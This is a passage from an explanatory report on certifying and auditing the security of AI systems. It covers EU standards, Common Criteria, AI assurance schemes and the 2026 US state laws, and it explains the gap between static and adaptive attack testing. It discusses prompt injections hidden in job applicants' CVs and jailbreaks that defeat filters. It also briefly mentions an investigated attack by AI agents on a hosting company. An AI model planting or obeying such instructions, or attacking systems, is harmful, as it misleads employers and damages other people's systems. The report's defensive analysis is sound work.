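Vague wording is a problem for ordinary robustness too. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that calling a system robust means little until somebody specifies "robustness of what" (the aspect of performance that should stay stable) and "robustness to what" (the changes it should withstand). The answers depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

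Two groups of researchers tested the robustness of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One group subjected a network that looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples to six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, and measured how often the attacks succeeded. The other group trained a network to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then checked whether it still worked on American ones. Neither test would have addressed the other system's main risk.

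European standardisers have so far aimed mainly for general, cross-sector standards. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the only international robustness document adopted at European level was an overview of assessment methods for neural networks. In a report, the Commission's Joint Research Centre called for a small number of requirements that would be general but "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission, in its formal request to the standards organisations, asked for more: verifiable specifications, testing procedures and at least a range of technical options.

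Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping the general standards for shared principles and terms, and adding field-specific standards that list the changes a system is likely to face. A public repository would collect recommended methods, and providers could suggest new ones without waiting years for a revised standard.

Tamponi's two questions are a good start, but security needs a third about what the attacker knows and how long the attacker can keep trying. The recruitment company can answer the first two by saying that its tool's ranking of candidates is robust to prompt injection, but that answer is compatible with an attack success rate of 1 percent or 90 percent.

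The repository would also have the same weakness as AutoAttack, one of the six attacks in the kidney-cancer example, because providers could build defences specifically against the listed attacks. It would be more useful if it also described how to construct a new attack.

### A trial self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried out a complete self-assessment on software that recognises emotions in faces. The software came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression, captured by a webcam. As there were no harmonised standards, they used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

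A rebuilt version of an older model classified about 54 percent of faces correctly among four emotions, but its confidence averaged about 27 percent, close to the 25 percent that random guessing would give. The original documentation reported only accuracy, which made the model look mediocre but usable, so an assessor reading it would have missed the problem.

They then added training data, enlarged the network and recorded the apparent gender, race and age of the people in the images. Accuracy rose to 68 percent, above the 60 percent they required, and confidence rose to 79 percent. The new model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

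They assessed only those two areas and, for lack of time, left out the others, including safety and security. Their robustness checks used blur, noise, poor lighting and simulated head coverings, all of which can happen by accident, and the study reports no deliberate attack. A reader who saw only the words "satisfies the certification requirements" could easily assume that the assessment had covered security and deliberate attacks.

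The trial also shows how much self-assessors decide for themselves. Autischer and colleagues accepted an accuracy of 46 percent for people aged 70 and over because they couldn't find more training data and older people weren't the installation's main audience. They reported the figure and said that other uses would require a fix. A company under pressure to launch might accept a vulnerability to attack for similar reasons and disclose less about it.

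Autischer and colleagues say their result doesn't establish legal compliance, since the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor a substitute for the Act's conformity assessment. The Act treats emotion recognition as a biometric use, so until the necessary harmonised standards exist, Article 43 would require a provider of such a system to use a notified body rather than assess itself.

### The case for general wording

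Legislators had good reasons to leave technical detail out of the Act. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before most people had heard of ChatGPT or prompt injection, yet its phrase about inputs designed to make a model err still fits an instruction hidden in a CV. If the law had required tests with the best attack programs of 2021, providers of language-model products would now be running tests designed for images. If it had named a benchmark, every developer would also have known which attacks to prepare for. Tamponi and colleagues cite evidence that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, whereas the Act took about three years from proposal to publication.

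General wording also lets the duty expand without an amendment by Parliament. In 2028, an authority can interpret "appropriate" to include testing with adaptive attacks, even if few companies did such testing in 2024.

Providers can't be sure how much security is enough. A cautious company may therefore spend too much, while a careless one picks the cheapest interpretation and waits for somebody to object, which could take years when providers assess themselves. The GDPR's test for whether a model is anonymous creates similar uncertainty.

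A rule can specify how to test a defence without being tied to a particular technology. It could require testers to know how the defence works, design attacks against it, and report their access, budget and success rate. This would have been good advice for image classifiers in 2018 and still is for agents, because it doesn't depend on a particular attack program or type of model. The need to survive technical change therefore explains why Article 15 has no list of approved attacks, but it doesn't explain why the Act has no requirement for adaptive attacks.

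### ETSI's finished standard

While CEN and CENELEC were still drafting, the third European standards organisation, ETSI, completed EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a catalogue entry, lists 6 January 2026 as the date it was published as a national standard in Slovenia. The standard isn't meant for academics who build systems purely for research and never deploy them, which would exempt many of the transport prototypes discussed earlier.

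The standard has thirteen principles, arranged over five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles, in brief |
|---|---|
| Design | Teach staff about AI threats; design for security as well as performance; assess threats and manage risks; keep people responsible |
| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate |
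| Deployment | Inform users and other affected people |
| Maintenance | Provide updates and patches; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models safely |

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the principle on testing uses both. Developers *shall* make sure that every model or system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. The organisations that operate the system *shall* test it again before they deploy it, with the developer's support. Both *should* use independent testers with relevant skills, but are not required to.

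HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* describes this as a firm stance, and says the standard calls for evaluating how systems respond to misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. HackerOne, which recruited the participants for Anthropic's first challenge, sells this kind of testing and would benefit from a strict reading of the standard. The requirement to test twice is still useful, because an employer may connect the recruitment tool to data its developer never anticipated.

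But the developer and the employer could both meet the two requirements by running the same collection of old injections. The testing principle doesn't specify what the attacker knows, a minimum attack budget or a maximum attack success rate. A strict assessor could use the separate principle on threats to argue that a company must test against informed attackers if it lists them among its threats, but that argument wouldn't apply to a company that didn't list them.

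ETSI has published more detailed material in two technical reports, which are not binding. One is a guide to implementing the requirements. The other, from 2024, describes security testing methods and groups attack techniques by what the attacker knows, including techniques for an attacker with full knowledge of the model. A certification body could make the full-knowledge techniques mandatory for the systems it certifies by writing them into its own requirements, along with a duty to adapt them to the defence.

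Until somebody does, the recruitment company can truthfully advertise that it tested its filter in line with a European standard for AI security. This would not give the filter a presumption of compliance with Article 15, because the Commission has not cited EN 304 223 for that purpose, but an employer comparing two products may not know that.

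## Security certification in use: Common Criteria and the AI schemes of 2026

Someone who buys a router or an AI product can't take it apart to find out how well it resists attack. For routers, smartcards and other conventional products, governments have long relied on certificates based on the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating IT security. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) counted 5,394 certified products in *Chain of trust*, about a third of them smartcards. Independent assessments of AI products are newer, and only some involve attacking the product.

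### How a router gets a certificate

A company that wants a Common Criteria certificate for a new router goes through four main steps:

1. The company draws a boundary around the part it wants evaluated, called the *target of evaluation*. Everything outside the boundary counts as the environment.
2. It writes a *security target*, a document listing its security claims, such as "the router refuses outdated encryption". It may base these on a *protection profile*, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.
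3. An accredited laboratory sets up the router by following the company's own instructions, tests the claims and looks for vulnerabilities.
4. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and, if it has no objection, issues the certificate. It publishes the security target and a summary report, but not the laboratory's full report.

In *SoK*, Patel (2026) draws on his experience as an evaluator to describe problems found during evaluations. A security target may list twelve combinations of encryption algorithms, but the evaluator finds only nine on the device. Or the device may accept a chain of digital certificates that the evaluator has deliberately broken. An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate.

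The EU adopted its own version, the EUCC, in January 2024 through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The regulation forbids self-assessment, which the AI Act allows for most high-risk systems. A company seeking a certificate must give the laboratory whatever it needs, including source code where necessary. The company must also promise that the products it sells under the certificate are "strictly identical" to the one evaluated. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years.

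### Matching the test to the attacker

A certificate also states how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Traditional Common Criteria certificates have seven assurance levels, though the US scheme has dropped them and evaluates every product in a category against the same protection profile. The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high". In July 2026, the networking company H3C (2026) announced a "substantial" certificate for its wireless controllers and access points.

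The EUCC level depends on the *vulnerability analysis*, in which evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. This analysis has five grades, of which 1 and 2 count as "substantial" and 3 to 5 as "high". At grade 1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and check whether the product has them. From grade 2, they also study the product's design for weaknesses nobody has reported. From grade 3, they test the product against a more capable attacker at each grade. The standard's methodology rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires.

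Grade 1 is therefore close to a static evaluation, while the higher grades require attacks designed against the particular product and set a limit on the attacker. Article 15 of the AI Act and the testing principle in ETSI's standard are both less specific.

Grades 4 and 5 are normally available only for types of product that already have an agreed evaluation method. In exceptional cases a laboratory or certification body can propose its own method to the national authority. So before an AI agent could be given the hardest test, someone would have to work out how to run that test on an agent.

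### A snapshot of one version

In the interview *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University, explains that a certified product that "meets the criteria" has met the criteria its vendor claimed, within the scope the vendor defined. A buyer needs to find the exact version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and the list of what is out of scope. The certification documents often run to about 100 pages, and they don't show what has changed or what flaws have been found since the evaluation.

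The boundary can exclude the most important risk. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the study behind much of the interview, mentions a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never attacked the camera through its network connection. Patel describes a subtler version, in which a company declares that some other system will check users' passwords, so the laboratory assumes the check works instead of testing it.

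*sec-certs* also used software to match certified products with a public vulnerability database and found matches for 362 products. It excluded smartcards, whose flaws rarely appear in the database. Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59 percent became public after the certification date. Perhaps nobody could have known about some of these at the time, and others may have been in parts outside the boundary, which the software couldn't distinguish from the evaluated parts. The figure therefore doesn't show that the laboratories were careless, but a buyer who relies on the certificate alone won't hear about any of these later vulnerabilities.

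Companies can keep a certificate current as the product changes. Under the European Commission's (2025) amendment to the EUCC, any change that may reduce the assurance expressed in the certificate is major and should lead to a re-evaluation. For minor changes, the wider Common Criteria system has shorter maintenance updates. The *sec-certs* team read 25 updates published after a vulnerability in the product had become public. In one, the company fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. In several others, companies dismissed a vulnerability as outside the boundary of the evaluation and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

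Strict evaluation does seem to have some benefit. For six of the nine evaluation requirements that the team examined, products held to a higher standard had less severe vulnerabilities on average. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of vulnerabilities, however, hardly varied with the strictness of the evaluation. Companies that pay for a strict evaluation may already be more careful, so the evaluation may explain only part of the difference in severity. Vendors also pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient.

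### What carries over to an AI model

Much of this system would suit the recruitment tool from the previous section. The company could name the exact versions of its model and filter, place both inside the boundary, and claim that an applicant can't improve a CV's ranking by hiding instructions in it. It could give the laboratory the filter's design, and the laboratory could play an applicant with a stated amount of skill and time and attack the tool. An employer would learn far more from the result than from a promise that security is "appropriate".

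The company could use the same loopholes. It could declare that all CVs come from trusted sources, much as the camera's evaluation assumed a trusted network, and the laboratory would then have no reason to test CVs with instructions planted in them. Or the company could leave the model outside the evaluation boundary and get a certificate that covers only the login page and the encryption.

Checking claims one by one is harder to carry over to AI. An evaluator can check whether a router offers an encryption algorithm, but can't list every possible input to the recruitment tool, which accepts anything an applicant can write. An attack text that fails once may also succeed on the next attempt. The laboratory can report an attack success rate, but someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

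A blocked attack is also hard to interpret. Patel points out that when a tester enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the device closed the connection but not why. The tester has to rely partly on notes to show that the device rejected the password for the right reason. The reason matters even more for an AI filter, which may block a known injection only because the wording is familiar.

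Frequent updates are another obstacle. Over five years, a developer may replace the model, rewrite its hidden instructions and retrain its filters many times, and customers who use the product over the internet may not notice. A requirement to keep the product "strictly identical" could make it less secure, because defences such as Anthropic's filters depend partly on fixing weaknesses as attackers find them.

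It is also not obvious which changes are minor. Rounding a model's parameters to save memory can bring back material that unlearning was supposed to remove, even though it looks like routine engineering. An assessor who approved the change without repeating the tests would miss this.

Checking for known flaws also reveals less about an AI product than about a router, because a model that blocks one malicious instruction may still follow a reworded version.

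In AI products, as in conventional ones, a flaw in one component can affect many products. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues traced 77 certified products that relied, directly or through other products, on a single certified chip. The chip used a software library with a flaw that let attackers recover secret keys. Germany and the Netherlands require the oldest certificate in such a chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Many AI products are built on a few underlying models, and 18 months would be a long time between evaluations of those models because skilled testers can find a new jailbreak in hours.

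### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation

One response to constant updates is to assess how a company works instead of what it has built. *Security Certification in the Age of Connected Cows*, from the industry group SAFECode, argues that certification of ordinary software should focus on the development process, because a product evaluation describes the product at one point in time and goes out of date increasingly quickly. This approach would be convenient for software companies, but the argument about evaluations going out of date is sound.

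ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach to AI. It is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to control its AI work. Certification bodies that audit companies against it include the British Standards Institution, which shares the initials BSI with Germany's federal cybersecurity office. Auditors review documents and records and talk to staff. They don't have to attack the company's models, so a company can be certified without anyone testing its defences against adaptive attacks.

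A certificate for the organisation can remain valid when a product changes. But the recruitment company could earn one by showing that it had identified hostile CVs as a risk, put someone in charge of it and scheduled regular tests of the filter. If those tests use only old injections, they will produce the same misleading 1 percent every year. A good auditor might ask whether the tests include new injections, but the certificate doesn't show whether anyone asked.

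### BSI's three schemes

BSI announced three more AI assessments on 14 October 2026 (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

The first is for biometric systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as emotion recognition. BSI's assessors follow the Act's procedure for notified bodies, reviewing the technical documentation, the company's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. BSI is still seeking designation as a notified body, so for now the scheme only helps companies prepare. Under the Act, a notified body that isn't satisfied with a provider's tests is supposed to run its own. These could include adaptive attacks, but the description of BSI's pilot contains no commitment to run them.

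In the second scheme, BSI tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarisation tools. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts, how good the summaries are, and whether the output is toxic. Testing the finished application is sensible because its behaviour depends on the customer's data, prompts and filters as well as on the underlying model. But the listed measures don't include any attacks, adaptive or otherwise. An assistant could do well on all of them and still follow an attacker's planted instruction to forward a user's private mail.

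The third scheme assesses how well a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular AI product. BSI uses two guides to managing AI risk, one from NIST and the other an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes gets a certificate, a technical report and the right to display BSI's Mark of Trust. The assessment is narrower than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and could reveal more about the product, but BSI's description again mentions no attack tests. A customer who sees only the Mark of Trust could easily assume that the product had undergone such tests.

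Other companies offer similar services. In March, the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a testing company, to assess the same kinds of biometric systems, but DEKRA hasn't announced that it has been designated a notified body either.

### Attack tests for AI security products

Two laboratories in Austin, Texas, announced programmes in 2026 that do involve attacks. The programmes test commercial products meant to protect AI systems, such as "AI firewalls", which screen a language model's inputs and outputs. The details below come from the laboratories' own press releases.

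SecureIQLab (2026) planned to test products from up to 20 vendors in 24 attack scenarios, including prompt injection, data extraction and poisoned documents. The plan usefully adds eight scenarios that check for false alarms, such as whether a product blocks a harmless message that quotes a malicious one. A product loses marks if it stops an attack without recording it, because the customer's security team then can't investigate.

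SecureIQLab says it pays for the tests itself and gives vendors no influence over them, which would avoid the conflict of interest in Common Criteria evaluations. It promised to publish a report on each vendor and a comparison of the vendors before Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference held in August. It also claims in its press release that the AI Act requires independent evaluation of high-risk systems. This is wrong for most high-risk systems, because the Act lets providers assess those systems themselves.

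The NSS Labs (2026) programme covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft, misuse of an agent's tools, and performance. It runs "hundreds of thousands" of attack variations and doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance. It tests products only on features their makers have publicly documented. This is fair to specialised products, but buyers have to check what the test left out, as they do with the boundary of a Common Criteria evaluation.

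Keeping the test cases secret prevents vendors from preparing for them, as they can with public benchmarks. But an evaluation that uses secret attacks can still be static. Neither laboratory says that its testers study each product and design attacks against it. SecureIQLab says it applies the same procedures to every product, which makes the scores easier to compare. Giving testers the same number of hours to adapt their attacks to each product could also be fair.

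The large number of variations doesn't show whether the NSS Labs tests are adaptive either. In the 2025 retest of language-model defences, short searches often succeeded because each attempt built on the results of earlier ones. A hundred such attempts may reveal more than a hundred thousand prepared in advance. The NSS Labs tests could still be adaptive, but buyers would need to see the detailed method and results to know.

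### Three certificates for one recruitment tool

Suppose the recruitment company buys an assessment of each kind and puts the logos on its website. The table shows what an employer could learn from them, with an adaptive attack test for comparison.

| Kind of assessment | Question it answers | What could still be true after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Management certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Does the company have a working system for managing AI risks? | It tests the filter only against old injections. |
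| Performance test, such as BSI's for language-model applications | Does the tool handle ordinary CVs well? | A hidden instruction puts a weak CV first. |
| Attack test with a prepared set of attacks | How many of those attacks does the filter stop? | A reworded attack succeeds 90 percent of the time. |
| Adaptive attack test | How often does an attacker who has studied the filter succeed, with a given budget? | A more skilled or better-funded attacker does better. |

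A good result in one row is weak evidence about the others. A careful company may well do better in all four, but the last row matters most to an employer worried about dishonest applicants.

### Is partial evidence better than none?

The best defence of these schemes is that buyers otherwise have only the supplier's word, and often not even that. Most products in the AI Agent Index had no public information about outside testing. An outsider can help buyers without attacking anything, by finding that a chatbot invents facts or that nobody at the company is responsible for security. Even prepared attacks can expose a bad product, as AgentDojo's fixed attack did with PromptGuard. Cheaper assessments also matter to small companies, few of which could afford a Common Criteria evaluation.

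Buyers may take the logo as assurance of something the assessor never checked. BSI cites a survey in which 67 percent of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. The survey shows demand for outside assessment, but how much trust is justified depends on what the organisation examined. An employer that drops its own security checks after seeing a performance certificate could end up worse off than one that saw no certificate. None of the sources measures how often this happens.

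The defence is therefore convincing when the buyer can see the scope of the assessment, and much less so when a product is advertised only as "independently assessed". Under the EUCC, a company may promote its product as certified only within the certificate's scope, and any label must show the assurance level, the grade of the vulnerability analysis and a code that links to the details. AI schemes could easily copy this rule, even before anyone agrees on how to attack a model. Official schemes may also arrive faster, since Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) reports that the Commission has proposed 12 months as the default time for developing a new one.

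## Who would certify: models of oversight and the US laws of 2026

Security certification involves four jobs: setting the requirements, testing the product, paying for the test and withdrawing approval when necessary. Common Criteria divides these jobs between the vendor, a laboratory and a certification body. The United States has no comparable system for AI models, but California, Illinois and New York have passed laws that partly settle who would do these jobs. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have also outlined a possible national system.

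### RAND's four models

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe four possible arrangements in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They studied seven existing US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

| Model | Who runs it | How they check developers | What a developer risks | Expected security | Burden on industry |
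|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests | Penalties, suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The federal programme that approves cloud services, extended to AI | Outside assessors, vulnerability scans | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and other interested groups | Outside auditors, vulnerability scans | Loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Low |
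| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | No common checks | Whatever customers decide | Low | Low |

Government-enforced standards would need an act of Congress and would cover every developer of high-risk general-purpose models. The institute could require protection strong enough to stop attacks by a hostile government. Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to be the most effective and the most expensive for companies.

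Authorisation for federal use would affect only developers that want to sell to the government. A developer can give up those sales if it finds the requirements too strict, which limits how strict the government can make them. But the voluntary design keeps costs down and is less likely to hold back innovation.

An industry consortium has even less power, because a developer that stays out mainly risks its reputation. The consortium may therefore choose lenient requirements to attract members. But developers know which measures are practical, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped write them.

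Under self-regulation, the government would help with standards, share intelligence about attackers, and let developers use its penetration testers and staff vetting. This would impose no burden, but security would vary from company to company.

These ratings are expert judgements about systems that don't exist yet. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one model over the others. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI could become and how far market pressure can be relied on to make companies careful.

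Only government-enforced standards require penetration tests. The federal and industry models rely on audits and on vulnerability scans, which usually look for known flaws and so resemble a static evaluation. Even a penetration test may not show whether a filter resists jailbreaks, because RAND's oversight models are also meant to prevent theft, and testers could spend all their time trying to steal a model's parameters.

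### What the state laws require

| Law | Main date | Whom it regulates | Outside audit of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Developers of the largest models | Required every year |
| California's SB 813 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Auditors who want official recognition | Voluntary |
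| California's AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Not required |

The New York and Illinois laws place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They cover "catastrophic risk", meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Their scope therefore includes filters against help with chemical weapons, like the ones Anthropic built for Claude, but not the recruitment tool or the mail filter from earlier examples.

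The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it applies mitigations and how it uses outsiders to assess whether they work. The developer must also hire an auditor each year to check that it has complied.

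Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test its chemical-weapons filter every year against published jailbreaks. If it runs the test, the auditor finds substantial compliance, even if an expert who studied the filter could get past it in a day. Another developer promises 1,000 hours of adaptive attacks and manages only 200. The auditor has to report the shortfall as a deviation if it is material, although the second developer learned far more about its filter. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less. Publishing the frameworks counteracts this a little, because critics can complain about weak ones.

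The auditor's access may also be too limited for an attack test. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the act doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor who wanted to attack the filter would have to argue that doing so was necessary to check compliance. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

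The audit report must describe its methodology, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so readers might learn from it that the auditor did not test the system with any attacks. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

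New York's January 2026 bill gives its framework nearly the same contents (New York State Senate, 2026). Earlier drafts also required an outside audit, but the final version dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's existing law on these developers doesn't require one either (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York does create an office with rule-making power in its Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If that power extends to test methods, the office could ask for adaptive attacks without a new law.

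### California regulates the auditors

California enacted its two laws on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency can reject a poor application, but the law doesn't require it to look for adaptive attacks. No developer has to hire a designated organisation, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

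The bill was originally much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions, shows that private organisations would originally have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from those that no longer met their requirements. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors.

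Legislators removed the certificates, the presumption and the commission. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. This change seems wise while the tests are so weak, because under the original bill a developer could have used a certificate based on old jailbreaks to defend itself in lawsuits by people harmed by a new one.

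AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state if they check the controls a company needs in order to comply with California law. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires them to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. They must also report any matter within the audit's scope that they didn't assess and any important gap in their access. An auditor hired to judge a filter's resistance to attack might therefore have to report that nobody tried an adaptive attack. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it. A firm that attacks a product only because its maker asked probably doesn't need to register.

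The provisions on frameworks, audits and auditors in these four laws do not require mitigations to be tested against adaptive attackers. They also create no approval for models, so they give nobody the power to withdraw one. California can suspend or remove an auditor, and Illinois can fine a developer.

None of the state laws matches a RAND model exactly. Illinois's law comes closest to government-enforced standards by requiring audits, but it leaves developers to write most of the requirements, much as they would under self-regulation. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it fits the self-regulation model.

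### Who pays the assessor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids either party from holding a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer can still hire a less strict auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

California's rules on registered auditors are more detailed. An auditor may not assess a system it helped design. It also may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the matter under audit within the previous 12 months, and its staff may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version also banned staff from taking such a job for a year after the audit. The final law dropped that ban, so they could accept an offer as soon as the audit ends.

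An assessor that charges nothing, has no contract with a company and owns no shares in it can still depend on that company, because testing a large model can be expensive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The news article *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The free access doesn't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI. It is unclear whether such access counts as a "financial interest" under the Illinois act.

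Assessors also have an interest in the rules themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a July 2026 agenda for the field, draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked developing audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. Both recommendations imply that the field has no agreed procedure for a security audit.

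Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of the three founded the company and own shares in it. According to the disclosure statement, the recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced the rankings. RAND, where several other authors work, gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them whether the method favoured the companies involved.

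That is a good way to handle a conflict of interest, though it can't remove one. The recommendations are still credible because the evidence for them doesn't depend on Irregular. European standards bodies, data protection authorities and US legislators have all written rules that don't specify the test method.

A company like Irregular has two opposing interests: it gains when legislators demand more testing, and it may also gain when a client gets a good result. Readers therefore have reason to be as wary of an assessor's advice on what the law should require as of its report that a paying client passed.

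### Finding people who can do the tests

In September 2025, under the previous government, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. It counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors are a relatively small part of that market. They face barriers including a shortage of qualified people and too little access to the systems they assess.

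"Assurance" covers many kinds of checking, from fairness to paperwork, so presumably far fewer than 524 companies can design a new attack on a well-defended model. The three retests of image classifiers came mostly from one small group of researchers. If every large developer needed an adaptive test each year, there might not be enough skilled attackers.

The state laws address competence only in general terms. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the largest models, but that expertise need not include breaking defences. California requires an audit team to have any specialised skills the audit calls for. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's rules, which also require competence. Few accountants can write a jailbreak, though they have long experience of staying independent from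 clients.

Registration could also discourage small specialists. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) puts the cost of running an earlier version of the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year. If the final version cost the same and 50 auditors split it equally through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford that more easily than a few researchers who are good at breaking filters.

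Guidance from NIST can help auditors plan their work. Its taxonomy of attacks gives them a shared vocabulary for an attacker's goals, knowledge and access. Auditors can use it to state which attacks a test covered, so readers can see which ones it left out. In August 2025, NIST also proposed "overlays" that would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no maximum attack success rate. But the frameworks that Illinois and New York require must explain how the developer incorporates national standards, so if NIST published a standard method for adaptive testing, the largest developers would have to explain publicly how they approach it. Mitch and colleagues also assume that NIST standards, "if developed", would inform a government-enforced regime.

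### Should existing law come first?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber's representative told legislators that AI auditing lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging an auditor's quality. The bill's supporters compared registered auditors to the accountants who check financial statements, on whom investors already rely. That comparison supports the Chamber's objection about standards, because accountants have agreed rules for what an audit must include.

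A broader objection is that legislators should clarify existing cybersecurity law before they create new regimes. Companies already have legal duties to protect personal data, and they may not deceive customers about what a product does. A regulator could announce that advertising a filter as "99 percent effective" is misleading if the maker tested it only against old attacks. This approach would cover mail filters and recruitment tools, which the laws on the largest models do not. It would also need no new institute and would spare companies overlapping audits. SB 813 partly addresses the concern about duplication by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept equivalent reports where practicable.

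Clarifying existing law has limits, however. Traditional cybersecurity rules are mainly about keeping intruders out, whereas a jailbreak usually comes from a customer who is allowed to use the system. Privacy and consumer law may apply only after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the harm comes from a chemical weapon. A regulator clarifying what "reasonable security" means for a filter also still has to decide what to assume the attacker knows and how long the test should last, just as anyone drafting a new regime would.

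The Chamber's point about standards does suggest that it would be sensible to agree on what a security audit of an AI model should contain before auditors have to register. California will require registration from January 2029, which leaves about two years to reach that agreement.

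## A security certificate for an AI model, worked through

Auditors and legislators will find it easier to agree on a test if they have a concrete proposal to argue about. The certificate below is hypothetical and covers an invented email assistant that reads a user's messages and can send replies without asking first. Its numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, and a real scheme might choose others.

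The outline comes from *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, in which the UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The Institute designed these steps for misuse by a model's own users, but they also apply to attacks by outsiders. The Institute accepts static evaluations as one kind of evidence, so a certificate has to set stricter requirements for the tests.

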